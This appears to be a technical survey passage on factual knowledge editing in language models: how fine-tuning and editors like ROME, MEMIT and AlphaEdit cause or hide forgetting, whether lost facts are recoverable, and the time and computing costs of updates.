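Suppose there are three batches, and the model scores 0.80 and 0.70 on the first two just after learning each. If it scores 0.60 and 0.75 on them after learning all three, backward transfer is (−0.20 + 0.05)/2, or −0.075. A positive value means later training helped on average. As with a net change in accuracy, gains on some batches can mask losses on others.

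The most accurate approach stored the questions and answers in a searchable memory and put the two closest matches in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Accuracy on the stored questions stayed nearly perfect, and average accuracy on rewordings was 78.6%. But accuracy on rewordings of older questions fell as the memory grew, because the search returned more irrelevant entries. A forgetting curve can therefore fall even when the system has erased nothing and changed no weights.

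Smaller streams of real changes also cause forgetting. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* used facts that change repeatedly, such as who runs Amazon. Standard LoRA learned the new facts well but had a forgetting rate of 55.3% for knowledge that earlier updates had stored in the adapter. Forgetting also grew with the total number of training examples.

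*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* followed Qwen3-8B through four monthly snapshots of Wikipedia and scored its answers on facts that had not changed. With one self-distillation method, the F1 score on these facts (which gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer) fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 over three snapshots. Another method, which optimised only the prompt, also improved scores on changed facts at the expense of stable ones. Its optimiser was rewarded for the changed facts and was given no stable ones.

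### Fine-tuning for another purpose

Updates that contain no facts can still damage earlier factual updates, for example when a developer corrects a model's facts and then fine-tunes it for an unrelated task. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues tested this in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026), using 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. They edited each model first, then trained it on commonsense questions or on HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts.

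The table shows success rates for 1,000 zsRE edits before and after training on the commonsense questions.

| Editor and model | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Most combinations lost edits, although the training data was unrelated to them. Full fine-tuning lost more edits than LoRA on average, but the two models here showed opposite results. GPT-J kept nearly all its edits through full fine-tuning and lost some with LoRA, while Llama 2 lost far more with full fine-tuning than with LoRA. In the comparisons the paper reports, training on HotpotQA usually caused more loss than training on the commonsense questions.

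Some edits that failed at first succeeded after the unrelated fine-tuning. One was meant to make the model give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, but before the fine-tuning the model answered "United States". Cheng, Youssef and colleagues suggest that other edits had been suppressing the answer "English" until fine-tuning erased them.

To count losses separately from such gains, they define an edit flip ratio, the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. The published ratios don't fit the success rates, though the measure itself is sound. With 10,000 CounterFact edits made by MEMIT, GPT-J's success rate started at 99.1% and fell by 4.8 percentage points after LoRA fine-tuning. Only 0.9% of the edits had failed beforehand, so even if all of those had succeeded afterward, at most about 6% of the successful edits could have flipped. The published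 ratio is 22.4%. The two scores presumably use different definitions of success, and the success rates are safer to rely on.

A similar problem affects the claim that fine-tuning only some layers removes more edits than fine-tuning all of them. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, the paper reports edit success rates of 57.8% when only the edited layers were trained, 60.3% when only the other layers were, and 90.6% when all layers were. But 90.6% is also the figure in the main results for a different model, GPT2-XL. The main results for Llama 2 are 52.4% with LoRA and 56.9% with DoRA, a related method. Based on those figures, training fewer layers doesn't remove more edits.

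The main finding doesn't depend on either claim. It means that a developer who receives an edited model and fine-tunes it has to retest the corrections. Developers also can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a malicious edit, because nearly all the edits survived in some combinations.

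## Whether a forgotten fact is erased or only out of reach

Suppose a model used to place Milan in Italy and answers "Greece" after fine-tuning. The training may have destroyed whatever linked Milan to Italy in the weights. Or it may have left that link intact but made "Greece" so probable in general that it outranks every other country. A flip rate counts one lost fact in both cases, but a developer can often recover a hidden fact with little effort and has to teach the model an erased one again.

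### Tests that look past a wrong answer

| Test | Sign that the fact survives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rank among the relation's own answers | Italy still beats the countries that the new facts never mention | A short list makes guessing easier |
| Log-probability | Italy is still more probable than before the model learned the fact | The rise may be too small to affect any reply |
| Other prompts | "Italy" returns after a rewording or some examples | A long search for prompts may find one that supplies the answer |
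| Brief retraining | Training on other old facts brings Italy back | Training on Milan itself would teach the fact again |
| Changing the weights | Undoing part of the update brings Italy back | Undoing all of it would always work |

A fact that passes one of these tests has probably survived, as long as the test couldn't have supplied the answer. Failing a test is weaker evidence of erasure, because the fact might still pass another. Log-probability is the least useful of them for predicting what users will get. In the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, facts that failed every strict question had typically kept most of their gain in log-probability.

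*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) offered an early explanation of why a different prompt can recover behaviour that seems lost. It suggested that a fine-tuned model treats too many prompts as examples of the task it was just trained on. The behaviour came back when the prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data.

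Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, saw something similar with real facts. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions, its exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA, a general quiz, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. They also asked a set of these questions in multiple-choice form, and accuracy on that version hardly changed. Of 300 answers they examined that had gone from right to wrong, 77% were too long or in the wrong format, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of the 300. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore a change in how the model phrased its replies, made worse by exact-match scoring, although some replies did name the wrong person or thing.

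The best-known experiment using brief retraining is by Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. At each stage, they also trained a copy of the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that other half was nearly 100% for the copy taken after 150 steps and 96% for the copy taken at the end of fine-tuning.

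They call this spurious forgetting, and argue that the model had lost its "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply what it has stored to a given kind of question. The retraining wasn't especially brief, since it used half of the old questions. In another experiment, they needed only ten examples to raise a chatbot's refusal rate on harmful requests from 0% back to about 99%. That is weaker evidence that what the model first learned had survived, because a model may be able to learn to refuse from ten examples alone, whereas it couldn't learn a stranger's birthday from examples that don't include it.

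### Recall that returns without any old facts

Palit and colleagues found a case where a model recovers old facts as it continues to train on new ones. They trained the small eight-layer Transformer described earlier on biographies of 4,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a hometown and an employer. The 2,000 people in group A had attributes from one half of the possible values, and the 2,000 in group B had attributes from the other half.

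They then fine-tuned the model only on 500 new people. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of groups A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from group B's half, recall of group B barely changed at first. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned most of the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then slowly declined.

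In the main version of the network, which has only attention layers, recall of group A fell from 100% to 12% and was 29% at the end of training. In a version that also has feed-forward layers, as ordinary language models do, recall fell to 53% at step 30, rose to 93% and then declined to 75%. Each attribute has well over a hundred possible values, too many for guessing to explain the recovery, and the new biographies contain nothing about group A, so the information must have survived the drop in recall.

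### How the old facts become hidden

Palit and colleagues explain the three phases with a much simpler network. Each fact has a key, a vector that stands for the question:

k_i = √α · μ + √(1−α) · e_i.

Here μ is the same for every fact, e_i is a random direction specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys overlap. In the biographies, all questions about hometowns have similar wording, so their keys overlap. One weight matrix maps the key to a hidden state h_i, a normalization step rescales h_i to a fixed length, and a second matrix maps the result to a score for each answer.

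Training on n new facts moves the hidden state of an old fact a at the rate

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b,

where δ_b is the error of new fact b, the direction that would make its loss rise fastest. The formula resembles the one in Kaplan and colleagues' model of memory. The random parts of the keys are almost perpendicular to each other, so every overlap k_b · k_a is close to α. This leaves

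dh_a/dt ≈ −α · δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error over the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on which old fact is involved, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction at the same speed.

When all the new answers lie in one half, the average error is large because every new fact pushes the scores towards that half. If the new answers come from both halves, most of these pushes cancel, and no collapse occurs.

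Suppose the hometown of someone in group A is Boston, and the model gives Boston an invented score of 8, Denver (from the same half) 5 and Lagos (from the other half) 3. If the shared shift adds 7 to every answer in the other half, Lagos rises to 10 and the model gives the wrong answer. Boston still scores higher than Denver, and it will rank first overall again as soon as the shift goes away. This is why most of group A's correct answers still ranked first within their own half at the lowest point of the collapse.

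### Why the shift reverses and what it leaves behind

The recovery depends on the normalization step, which rescales every hidden state to a fixed length. As a shift grows, it therefore shrinks the part that identifies the individual fact. If that part has length 5 and a shift at right angles to it has length 12, their sum has length 13, so the part falls from 100% of the total length to 5/13, or 38%.

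At first this helps the model learn. The individual parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers, so shrinking them lowers the loss. Once they point to the right answers, the shift gets in the way of the new facts too, and training starts to undo it. In the simplified equation, the size of the shift, s, grows when

σ · m_shared − s · m_individual

is positive and shrinks when it is negative. Here σ is the length of the individual part. The margin m_shared measures how strongly the shared direction favours the new facts' right answers over the model's current predictions, and m_individual measures the same for their individual parts. Early in training m_individual is negative, so the shift grows. The shared direction can choose the right half but not the right answer within it, so m_shared soon drops to almost zero. When m_individual turns positive, the whole expression becomes negative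 and the shift shrinks. Without normalization the second term disappears, and in the simple network the collapse is then permanent.

The erosion comes from the small overlaps that the approximation ignored. Each old key overlaps slightly with each new key, by a different random amount. These overlaps push each old fact differently, and no term in the equations reverses the pushes. When the simple network gave a wrong answer about group A, that answer matched the new fact with the closest key twice as often as it matched a random new fact.

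To test this explanation in the Transformer, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in the answer scores across group A for each attribute and subtracted that average from every person's scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The correction is the same for everyone, so it can't have added information about which hometown belongs to whom.

Blocking the shared shift throughout training in the simple network prevented the collapse but not the erosion. Recall of group A after 5,000 steps was 45% with the block and 51% without it. Replay also reduced the collapse more than the erosion. Repeating 16 of the 128 old facts during training raised the lowest recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

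### The test on OLMo 2

The biographies were designed to produce a shared shift, but real training data may not produce one. Palit and colleagues therefore fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B in two experiments and tracked the 422 CounterFact facts described earlier. In one experiment, the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities, countries and languages. In the other, they were about real products whose manufacturers were new to the model. None of the new answers in either experiment began with the same token as an old one.

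With both kinds of new facts, recall of the old facts rose briefly, because of the 47 answers the model already ranked first, and then dropped. It partly recovered with the invented people, but kept falling with the products, even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute this difference to the names. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, but a product's name often hints at the type of manufacturer, as a car model suggests a carmaker. In their explanation, the shared direction therefore remains useful for the products, and training never removes it.

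Palit and colleagues then tried to remove the shift from the weights. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple changes, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The largest of these is the top singular direction of the update. In the simple network, the shared shift comes from a single such change. For OLMo, they subtracted the top direction from the update of each of 112 matrices, and as a control they subtracted a random direction of the same size. The table shows recall for the products and for the smaller of two sets of invented people.

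| New facts | Step | New facts recalled | Old facts recalled | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 3% | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 90% | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 46% | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 100% | 55% | 79% | 55% |

Recall of the old facts fell from 87% before fine-tuning to 55% after 400 steps on the products. Removing the top direction restored 24 of the 32 points lost, or 24 of 38 if the loss is measured from the early peak of about 93%. By either measure, most of the lost knowledge was therefore hidden rather than erased, although ordinary training never brought it back.

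The random control rules out that any change of the same size would help, but it is a weak test because a random direction has almost no effect on anything. A more serious objection is that the removal might just undo the training, since it also lowers recall of the new facts, from 90% to 40% for the invented people at step 400. Palit and colleagues addressed this by comparing models with equal accuracy on the new facts, and found that the edited model still recalled more of the old facts.

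Their explanation for the products is less certain. They studied only one pretrained model, and they acknowledge that the two sets of new facts differ in other ways. Shuffling the manufacturers among the same products would remove the hints without changing the names. If the old facts then recovered, the explanation would be much stronger.

### When to test

Testing only one checkpoint can make forgetting look worse or better than it is. At step 80 of OLMo's run on invented people, recall had fallen by 59 points, but removing one direction from each matrix brings back 49 of them. The Transformer with feed-forward layers showed almost no forgetting at its 93% peak, but later fell to 75%.

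It is therefore best to plot recall of old facts twice, once against training steps and once against accuracy on the new facts. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size in the attention-only Transformer, the lowest point in recall of old facts moved from step 34 to step 100, but accuracy on the new facts at that point was always between 36% and 44%. Two runs at very different steps may thus be at the same stage of learning. This holds only for a fixed number of new facts. With 125 new people instead of 500, the model recalled 89% of the new facts at the lowest point. The plot against steps is still necessary because accuracy on the new facts eventually reaches 100% and stops changing, while recall of the old facts keeps falling.

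Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, also found a fast process and a slow one, using an artificial grammar. They fine-tuned a model on text that never used some of the grammar's rules. The model soon stopped using those rules in its output, but it could still interpret them in its input for a very long time. The time until it stopped using them was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until its internal representations decayed was proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a third would make the first process three times slower and the second nine times slower, so a forgetting curve measured at one learning rate can't be converted to another just by rescaling its time axis.

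Luo and colleagues saw the same order of events in a model trained on English and French. After fine-tuning on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100. Adding French back to the training data restored it immediately, but only if the model's internal representations of French had not yet started to decay. Rules and languages aren't single facts, and Luo and colleagues attribute the slow decay to random noise in the updates rather than to overlap between particular facts. The two explanations lead to different predictions for long runs. In the simple network of Palit and colleagues, erosion slows as the errors on the new facts vanish, while noise can keep accumulating.

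### Old answers beneath an edit

An old answer often survives even when a knowledge editor deliberately replaces it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a small set of weights that keeps such edits in place. They used 3,000 CounterFact edits to train a mask that sets some entries of an edited matrix to zero, then applied it to edits of other facts. One mask served all the edits made with a given editor and model, so it couldn't store the old answer for each.

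| Editor and model | Entries set to zero | Old answer beats new one | Top prediction matches the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, the old answer beat the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. The last column is better evidence of recovery because it isn't limited to comparing two answers.

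Holmov and colleagues also traced how each part of the model contributes to the answer. The edited matrix produces an unusually strong signal, and later attention layers respond to it so much that they override the old fact. The mask removes this excess attention. They call the mechanism necessary for an edit to succeed, which is a little too strong, because 38% of ROME's edits still worked when the mask was kept in place during editing, down from 98% without it.

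These results may not apply to fine-tuning. ROME changes one layer and MEMIT a few, so the other layers still contain whatever they contributed to the old answer. Full fine-tuning can change every layer, and Holmov and colleagues didn't test it.

Old answers can also return without any change to the edited weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a short sequence of input vectors to place before each question. Across three models and five editing methods, the sequence restored the original model's top prediction for 80% of edited facts left out of its training. A version made of ordinary text restored 49%.

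### Who can use a recoverable fact

Baser and colleagues needed 1,000 edited facts with known old answers to train their prefix, and Holmov and colleagues needed 3,000 for their mask. Someone who sees only the model's replies has no such list and usually can't change the weights, but can reword the question or add examples. This worked well for the quiz answers in Chen and colleagues' study, where the problem was mostly format. If a fact appears only after a trained prefix or a change to the weights, it is lost for most users, so counting it in the flip rate is correct.

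Developers can remove the top direction of an update using only the weights from before and after training, without a list of the old facts. But this also removes some of the new facts, so it is more useful for diagnosing forgetting than for repairing it.

If the goal is to delete a fact, such as private information, the deletion has failed if the fact can be recovered. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) studied models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge. Models in which the targeted knowledge remained more accessible tended to need fewer training steps to recover it (a rank correlation of −0.70). The accessibility measure couldn't predict which facts would return.

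Deleted knowledge can also return by accident. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), removing knowledge of the Eiffel Tower from a model with half a billion parameters raised the loss on that knowledge from 0.05 to 8.91. After two unrelated concepts were also removed, the loss fell to 4.85. This is still a probability of less than 1%, so the model was far from answering correctly, but the result of a deletion test run before the later removals would have been out of date.

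Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the most detailed explanations come from studies of invented facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that large models also store facts they can't readily produce. Models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the tested facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when answering directly. When the models could reason first, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. The experiment didn't involve teaching the models new facts, so it doesn't show how much knowledge fine-tuning makes hard to recall in models of that size. But a test of direct answers may count a fact as lost when the model could still recall it by reasoning first.

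## Time and computing cost of an update

If an update damages too many other facts, a developer can restore the old weights and try again with different settings. The number of attempts a developer can make depends on how much time and computing each one takes. Papers usually report only the average time per edit, which is one row of this table.

| Cost | What it covers | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
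| Preparation | Training an editor network, computing matrices, searching for the best layer | Each new model |
| Time per fact | Changing the weights | Each new fact |
| Waiting time | The delay between receiving one fact and having an updated model | Facts that have to go through the same run |
| Memory | Weights, gradients and intermediate results on the GPU | Model size and trained parameters |
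| Training text | Writing or generating examples of each fact | Examples per fact |
| Evaluation | Testing target facts, retained facts and general ability | Test questions and checkpoints |

### Preparation and the break-even point

If a method needs preparation time P and then a time c for each fact, n facts take

T = P + n × c.

Suppose method A needs more preparation than method B but less time per fact. Setting the two totals equal gives the break-even number of facts:

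n* = (P_A − P_B) / (c_B − c_A).

Method B takes less computing time than method A to add fewer than n* facts, and more time to add more than n*. If one method has both a longer setup time and a longer time per fact, it takes longer for any number of facts.

Before the editing methods ROME and MEMIT can change a model, they need a matrix for each edited layer that summarises how the layer responds to ordinary text, usually computed from about 44 million tokens of Wikipedia. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes about 6 hours per layer for GPT-J on one A6000 GPU. ROME edits one layer, so it needs about 6 hours of preparation, while MEMIT edits six and needs about 36.

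*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* gives two times for 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J. Finding a target vector for every fact takes 6.54 hours, and changing the weights takes another 0.90 hours. The second stage alone comes to 0.32 seconds per fact, but both stages together come to 2.68 seconds. The vectors belong in the time per fact because every new fact needs its own. ROME's 12.3 hours for the same number of edits come to 4.43 seconds per fact, so

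n* = (36 − 6) × 3,600 / (4.43 − 2.68) ≈ 62,000.

MEMIT is faster per fact, but ROME would take less total time for updates of fewer than about 62,000 facts. This figure is rough because the two papers may have used different GPUs, and it doesn't account for ROME's accuracy, which collapses long before that many edits.

Most of MEMIT's preparation is unnecessary. MEMIT has to invert a square matrix, which requires roughly as many independent vectors as the matrix has rows (16,384 for GPT-J). Gupta and colleagues found that using the bare minimum made editing worse, but that twice the minimum worked about as well on GPT-J as the usual 44 million vectors. They recommend ten times the minimum, which is less than 0.4% of the usual number. If the time falls in proportion, MEMIT's preparation shrinks from 36 hours to about 8 minutes, and the break-even point with ROME falls to about 230 facts. They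 did not test long sequences of edits or general ability, so the smaller sample may have drawbacks there.

Newer models need the same preparation. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes roughly 56 hours for Llama 3 8B on one A100 GPU, for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The paper's own editor avoids this step by using the model's weights, instead of sample text, to calculate which changes to allow. It also chooses the layers for each fact in a single run of the model.

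Fine-tuning needs no such matrix, but someone still has to choose which weights to train. Yang and colleagues tried 160 locations in Llama 3 8B with 1,000 facts each. At the 0.27 seconds per fact they report for their final method, LocFT-BF, this search would take 12 hours, not counting testing. For larger Qwen models, they skipped the search and reused either the layer that worked in the smallest Qwen model or the layer at the same relative depth. Both choices worked well.

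### Time and parameters in the ranking benchmark

Cheng and colleagues define an efficient editor as one that needs few training resources, and they use the number of trained parameters as the measure. Their tables also have a time column. These are the figures for edits to FB15k-237:

| Method | Trained parameters | Time | Time relative to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 121 million | 0.103 | 1.0 |
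| K-Adapter | 32.5 million | 0.056 | 0.5 |
| CALINET | 0.9 million | 0.257 | 2.5 |
| KE | 88.9 million | 0.368 | 3.6 |
| MEND | 59.1 million | 0.280 | 2.7 |
| KGEditor | 38.9 million | 0.226 | 2.2 |

KGEditor trains about a third as many parameters as fine-tuning, but takes 2.2 times as long on this dataset and 1.9 to 2.1 times as long on the other three. The paper's claim that KGEditor is much more efficient than fine-tuning in both time and resources is therefore right for parameters but wrong for time. KGEditor is still the fastest of the four specialised editors on all four datasets.

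The column has no unit, and the paper doesn't explain what was timed. The most natural reading is seconds per edit. If so, the 3,087 test edits would take 5.3 minutes with fine-tuning and 11.6 minutes with KGEditor. The ratios between the methods' times are the same in any unit.

The time column may also exclude the time spent training the editors. Cheng and colleagues first train each editor on one set of facts and then test it on another. If the column covers only testing, KGEditor needs more preparation than fine-tuning as well as more time per fact, so it would be slower for any number of edits. Its advantage is that it preserves more of the retain set.

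The number of trained parameters is a poor predictor of speed. CALINET trains by far the fewest parameters but takes 2.5 times as long as fine-tuning. KGEditor trains 38.9 million parameters for edits and 58.7 million for additions, yet its time falls from 0.226 for edits to 0.203 for additions. Even if a method trains only a few weights, every example has to pass through the whole model, and a predictor network adds more computation.

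The number of trained parameters matters more for memory. For every trained weight, Adam, a common training algorithm, stores two running averages in addition to the gradient. At four bytes each, these three numbers add 1.45 GB for all 121 million weights of the BERT model and 0.47 GB for KGEditor, a difference that hardly matters on a modern GPU. For all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, they add 96 GB, more than an 80 GB A100 can hold.

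### Timings on larger models

Yang and colleagues timed several methods on 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B. One of them, RLEdit, trains a predictor network by reinforcement learning.

| Method | Seconds per edit | Total for 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| UltraEdit | 0.22 | 11 minutes |
| LocFT-BF | 0.27 | 13.5 minutes |
| RLEdit | 0.58 | 29 minutes |
| MEMIT | 9.90 | 8.3 hours |
| AlphaEdit | 12.31 | 10.3 hours |
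| WISE | 14.42 | 12.0 hours |

UltraEdit is slightly faster than LocFT-BF but stored only about a third of the facts. AlphaEdit's 10.3 hours presumably exclude its preparation, since Eskandar and colleagues measured 56 hours for that step alone. Including the preparation raises AlphaEdit's average to about 80 seconds per fact for the first 3,000 edits. The preparation adds less time per fact as the number of edits grows, but even without it AlphaEdit takes about 46 times as long per fact as LocFT-BF.

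These averages depend heavily on the model and the dataset. UltraEdit took 0.04 seconds per edit on Mistral and 0.27 on Qwen2.5, although both models have about 7 billion parameters. LocFT-BF took twice as long per fact on WikiBigEdit as on zsRE, with the same Llama model.

Software can make an equally big difference. When Yang and colleagues ran LocFT-BF in LlamaFactory, a widely used fine-tuning library, its time on zsRE fell from 0.27 seconds to 0.04 seconds. Full fine-tuning took 0.21 seconds in the same library, about five times as long. Comparing full fine-tuning in LlamaFactory with LocFT-BF in the original code would therefore make training every weight look faster than training one matrix.

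The advantage of training a single matrix makes sense within one library. LocFT-BF trains a matrix in layer 22 of Llama's 32 layers, so the program can stop calculating gradients there instead of continuing back to the first layer.

Park and Jo report that editing one fact in LLaDA took 8.7 seconds on one H200 GPU, or about 70 minutes for 500 facts. Dream, a similar model with 7 billion parameters, took 4.5 seconds per fact. The difference may be due to their correction for longer answers, which needed four times as many optimisation steps as usual on LLaDA but only twice as many on Dream. They also tested every block of four neighbouring layers on 500 facts to find the best place to edit. A model with 32 layers has 29 such blocks, so at 70 minutes each this search would take about 34 hours.

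The times of 8.7 seconds for LLaDA and 12.31 seconds for AlphaEdit don't show that LLaDA is easier to edit, because the models and methods differ and Yang and colleagues don't name their GPU.

*UltraEdit* (2025) reports a method that edits more than seven times faster than earlier methods, uses less than a quarter of their GPU memory, and can make up to 2 million edits. At 0.22 seconds each, 2 million edits would take about five days.

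### Average time and waiting time

LocFT-BF cycles through the whole collection of facts, so none of them is ready until the run ends. A run of 3,000 facts takes 13.5 minutes, an average of 0.27 seconds per fact, but even an urgent correction in that run takes the full 13.5 minutes to reach users.

The difference grows when facts arrive over time. Suppose a developer retrains on the whole stored collection after every arrival, as Yang and colleagues suggest when updates can't wait. If training time is proportional to the number of facts, the run after the nth arrival takes 0.27 × n seconds, and all the runs together take

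0.27 × (1 + 2 + … + 3,000) = 0.27 × 4,501,500 ≈ 1.2 million seconds,

or about 14 days.

| When LocFT-BF runs | Total training time for 3,000 facts | Length of the last run |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after all the facts have arrived | 13.5 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| After every 100 facts | 3.5 hours | 13.5 minutes |
| After every fact | 14 days | 13.5 minutes |

Whether 14 days is too long depends on how quickly the facts arrive. At a steady 100 a day, a new fact arrives every 14.4 minutes and all 3,000 take a month. One GPU could just keep up with retraining after every fact until the collection reached 3,200 facts. Daily batches would reduce the training to 3.5 hours over the month but delay some facts by almost a day. With the LlamaFactory version, retraining after every fact would take about two days in total, with the last run taking two minutes.

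Retraining after every fact eventually makes LocFT-BF slower than AlphaEdit, which doesn't need to repeat its earlier edits. Once there are 46 stored facts, a LocFT-BF run takes longer than AlphaEdit's average of 12.31 seconds per fact. After about 90 facts, LocFT-BF has also used more time in total, or after about 1,270 if AlphaEdit's 56 hours of preparation are included. However, AlphaEdit may take longer than its average to edit a single fact, because Yang and colleagues chose a batch size that worked well for each method.

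Extra GPUs can shorten a MEMIT update because its target vectors don't depend on each other. Eight GPUs could find the vectors for 10,000 facts in about 0.8 hours instead of 6.5, which would cut the whole update from 7.4 hours to 1.7. The total computation would still be 7.4 GPU-hours. ROME can't divide its edits this way because each one starts from the weights that the previous edit produced.

### How many examples a fact needs

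Training time also depends on how often each fact has to appear in the training text. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into a model's training text and tracked the log-probability of the right answers, which rose immediately after each exposure and then fell until the next one.

What a model retains therefore depends on how much fades between exposures as well as on the number of exposures. As a simplified example, suppose each exposure adds 1 to the log-probability and half of the accumulated gain fades before the next exposure. The gain just after each exposure is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it never passes 2, however often the fact appears. If the exposures are closer together and only a tenth fades between them, the gain can approach 10.

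The number of exposures needed also depends on the test. In the same experiments, an exposure helped most with recalling the original text, less with rewordings, and least with questions that combined facts. A developer who stops training when the model can repeat a sentence will therefore underestimate how many exposures the harder questions need.

Repeating identical text raised the log-probability more than paraphrases did, but the gain faded faster and the two ended at a similar level, so by this measure paraphrases had no lasting benefit over repetition. But O'Neill and colleagues found a large benefit from varied examples when they fine-tuned a model and graded its written answers. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a rise in log-probability may be too small to change an answer.

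The amount of training text varies enormously between the experiments described so far:

| Experiment | Texts about each fact | Other texts for each fact |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, five passes through zsRE | 1, seen five times | None |
| O'Neill and colleagues, varied examples | 24 | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, FACTPROP | 150, seen up to eight times | 500 |
| Slocum and colleagues, synthetic documents | 40,000 | 40,000 |

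Counting arithmetic operations makes it possible to compare these costs without knowing the hardware. A common estimate for training is 6 operations per parameter per token. If the texts used by Slocum and colleagues average 500 tokens, training a 70-billion-parameter model on all 80,000 takes

6 × 70 billion × 40 million ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations

for a single fact. A 30-token question and answer seen five times would take about 270,000 times fewer. LoRA needs somewhat less than this estimate because it doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights. Another model also has to generate the 40,000 synthetic documents, which is another 20 million tokens. That expense may be reasonable for a fact that the model has to defend against objections, but not for updating thousands of job titles.

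Adding some variety to the training prompts takes almost no extra work. Yang and colleagues added five copies of each CounterFact prompt with random text in front, and success on the test's altered prompts rose from 33.2% to 50.9% for Llama and from 11.8% to 44.9% for Qwen. The same few openings can be used for every fact, so there is little to write. But the test's altered prompts are also the original prompts with irrelevant text in front, so this test favours the method. Yang and colleagues don't report the extra training time. Even if the five added copies made LocFT-BF's 0.38 seconds per CounterFact edit six times as long, each edit would take 2.3 seconds, compared with 10.60 for AlphaEdit.

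### The cost of testing

Testing can take longer than the update. Yang and colleagues searched 160 locations in Llama and tested general ability on only three tasks to save resources. Two of these, MMLU and the maths test GSM8K, have a total of 29,819 questions in the versions used for the main results. Asking every question for each location would require 4.8 million answers. At a hundredth of a second each, this would take 13 hours, slightly more than the estimated training time.

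Tests that use another model as a judge also cost money, so developers of a fast method can make more edits than they can afford to check. *UltraEdit* used a judge only for zsRE because of the expense, and did not check how well the edited models performed after 2 million edits.

### What a timing report should state

Park and Jo name their GPU, give the total time for two numbers of facts, and say that time grows roughly in proportion. That is already enough for a reader to estimate the cost of a larger update on similar hardware. For a fair comparison between methods, a report should state:

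- the model, dataset, GPU type, number of GPUs, software and batch size;
- the preparation time, including any search for layers or settings, and whether later updates to the same model can reuse the result;
- the total time for at least two different numbers of facts, and the time for one fact on its own;
- whether a new fact requires training on the earlier ones again;
- the peak GPU memory and the number of trained parameters;
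- the number of texts per fact, their length, the number of passes, and the cost of generating them;
- the time and money spent on testing;
- the success rate when the clock stopped, and the test that produced it.

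## Comparing methods that trade learning, forgetting and time

Updates that store more new facts usually damage more old ones. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, gave an early statement of this trade-off. They fine-tuned a model on the changed facts while limiting how far its weights could move. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the new ones, training should

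minimise the average loss on the changed facts, subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ.

Ideally, fine-tuning would limit the rise in loss on the unchanged facts directly, but that takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of them. Limiting how much the weights change takes less computation and serves as a substitute, because a model whose weights have barely changed gives nearly the same answers as before. In the version that gave the most stable results, no single weight may change by more than δ.

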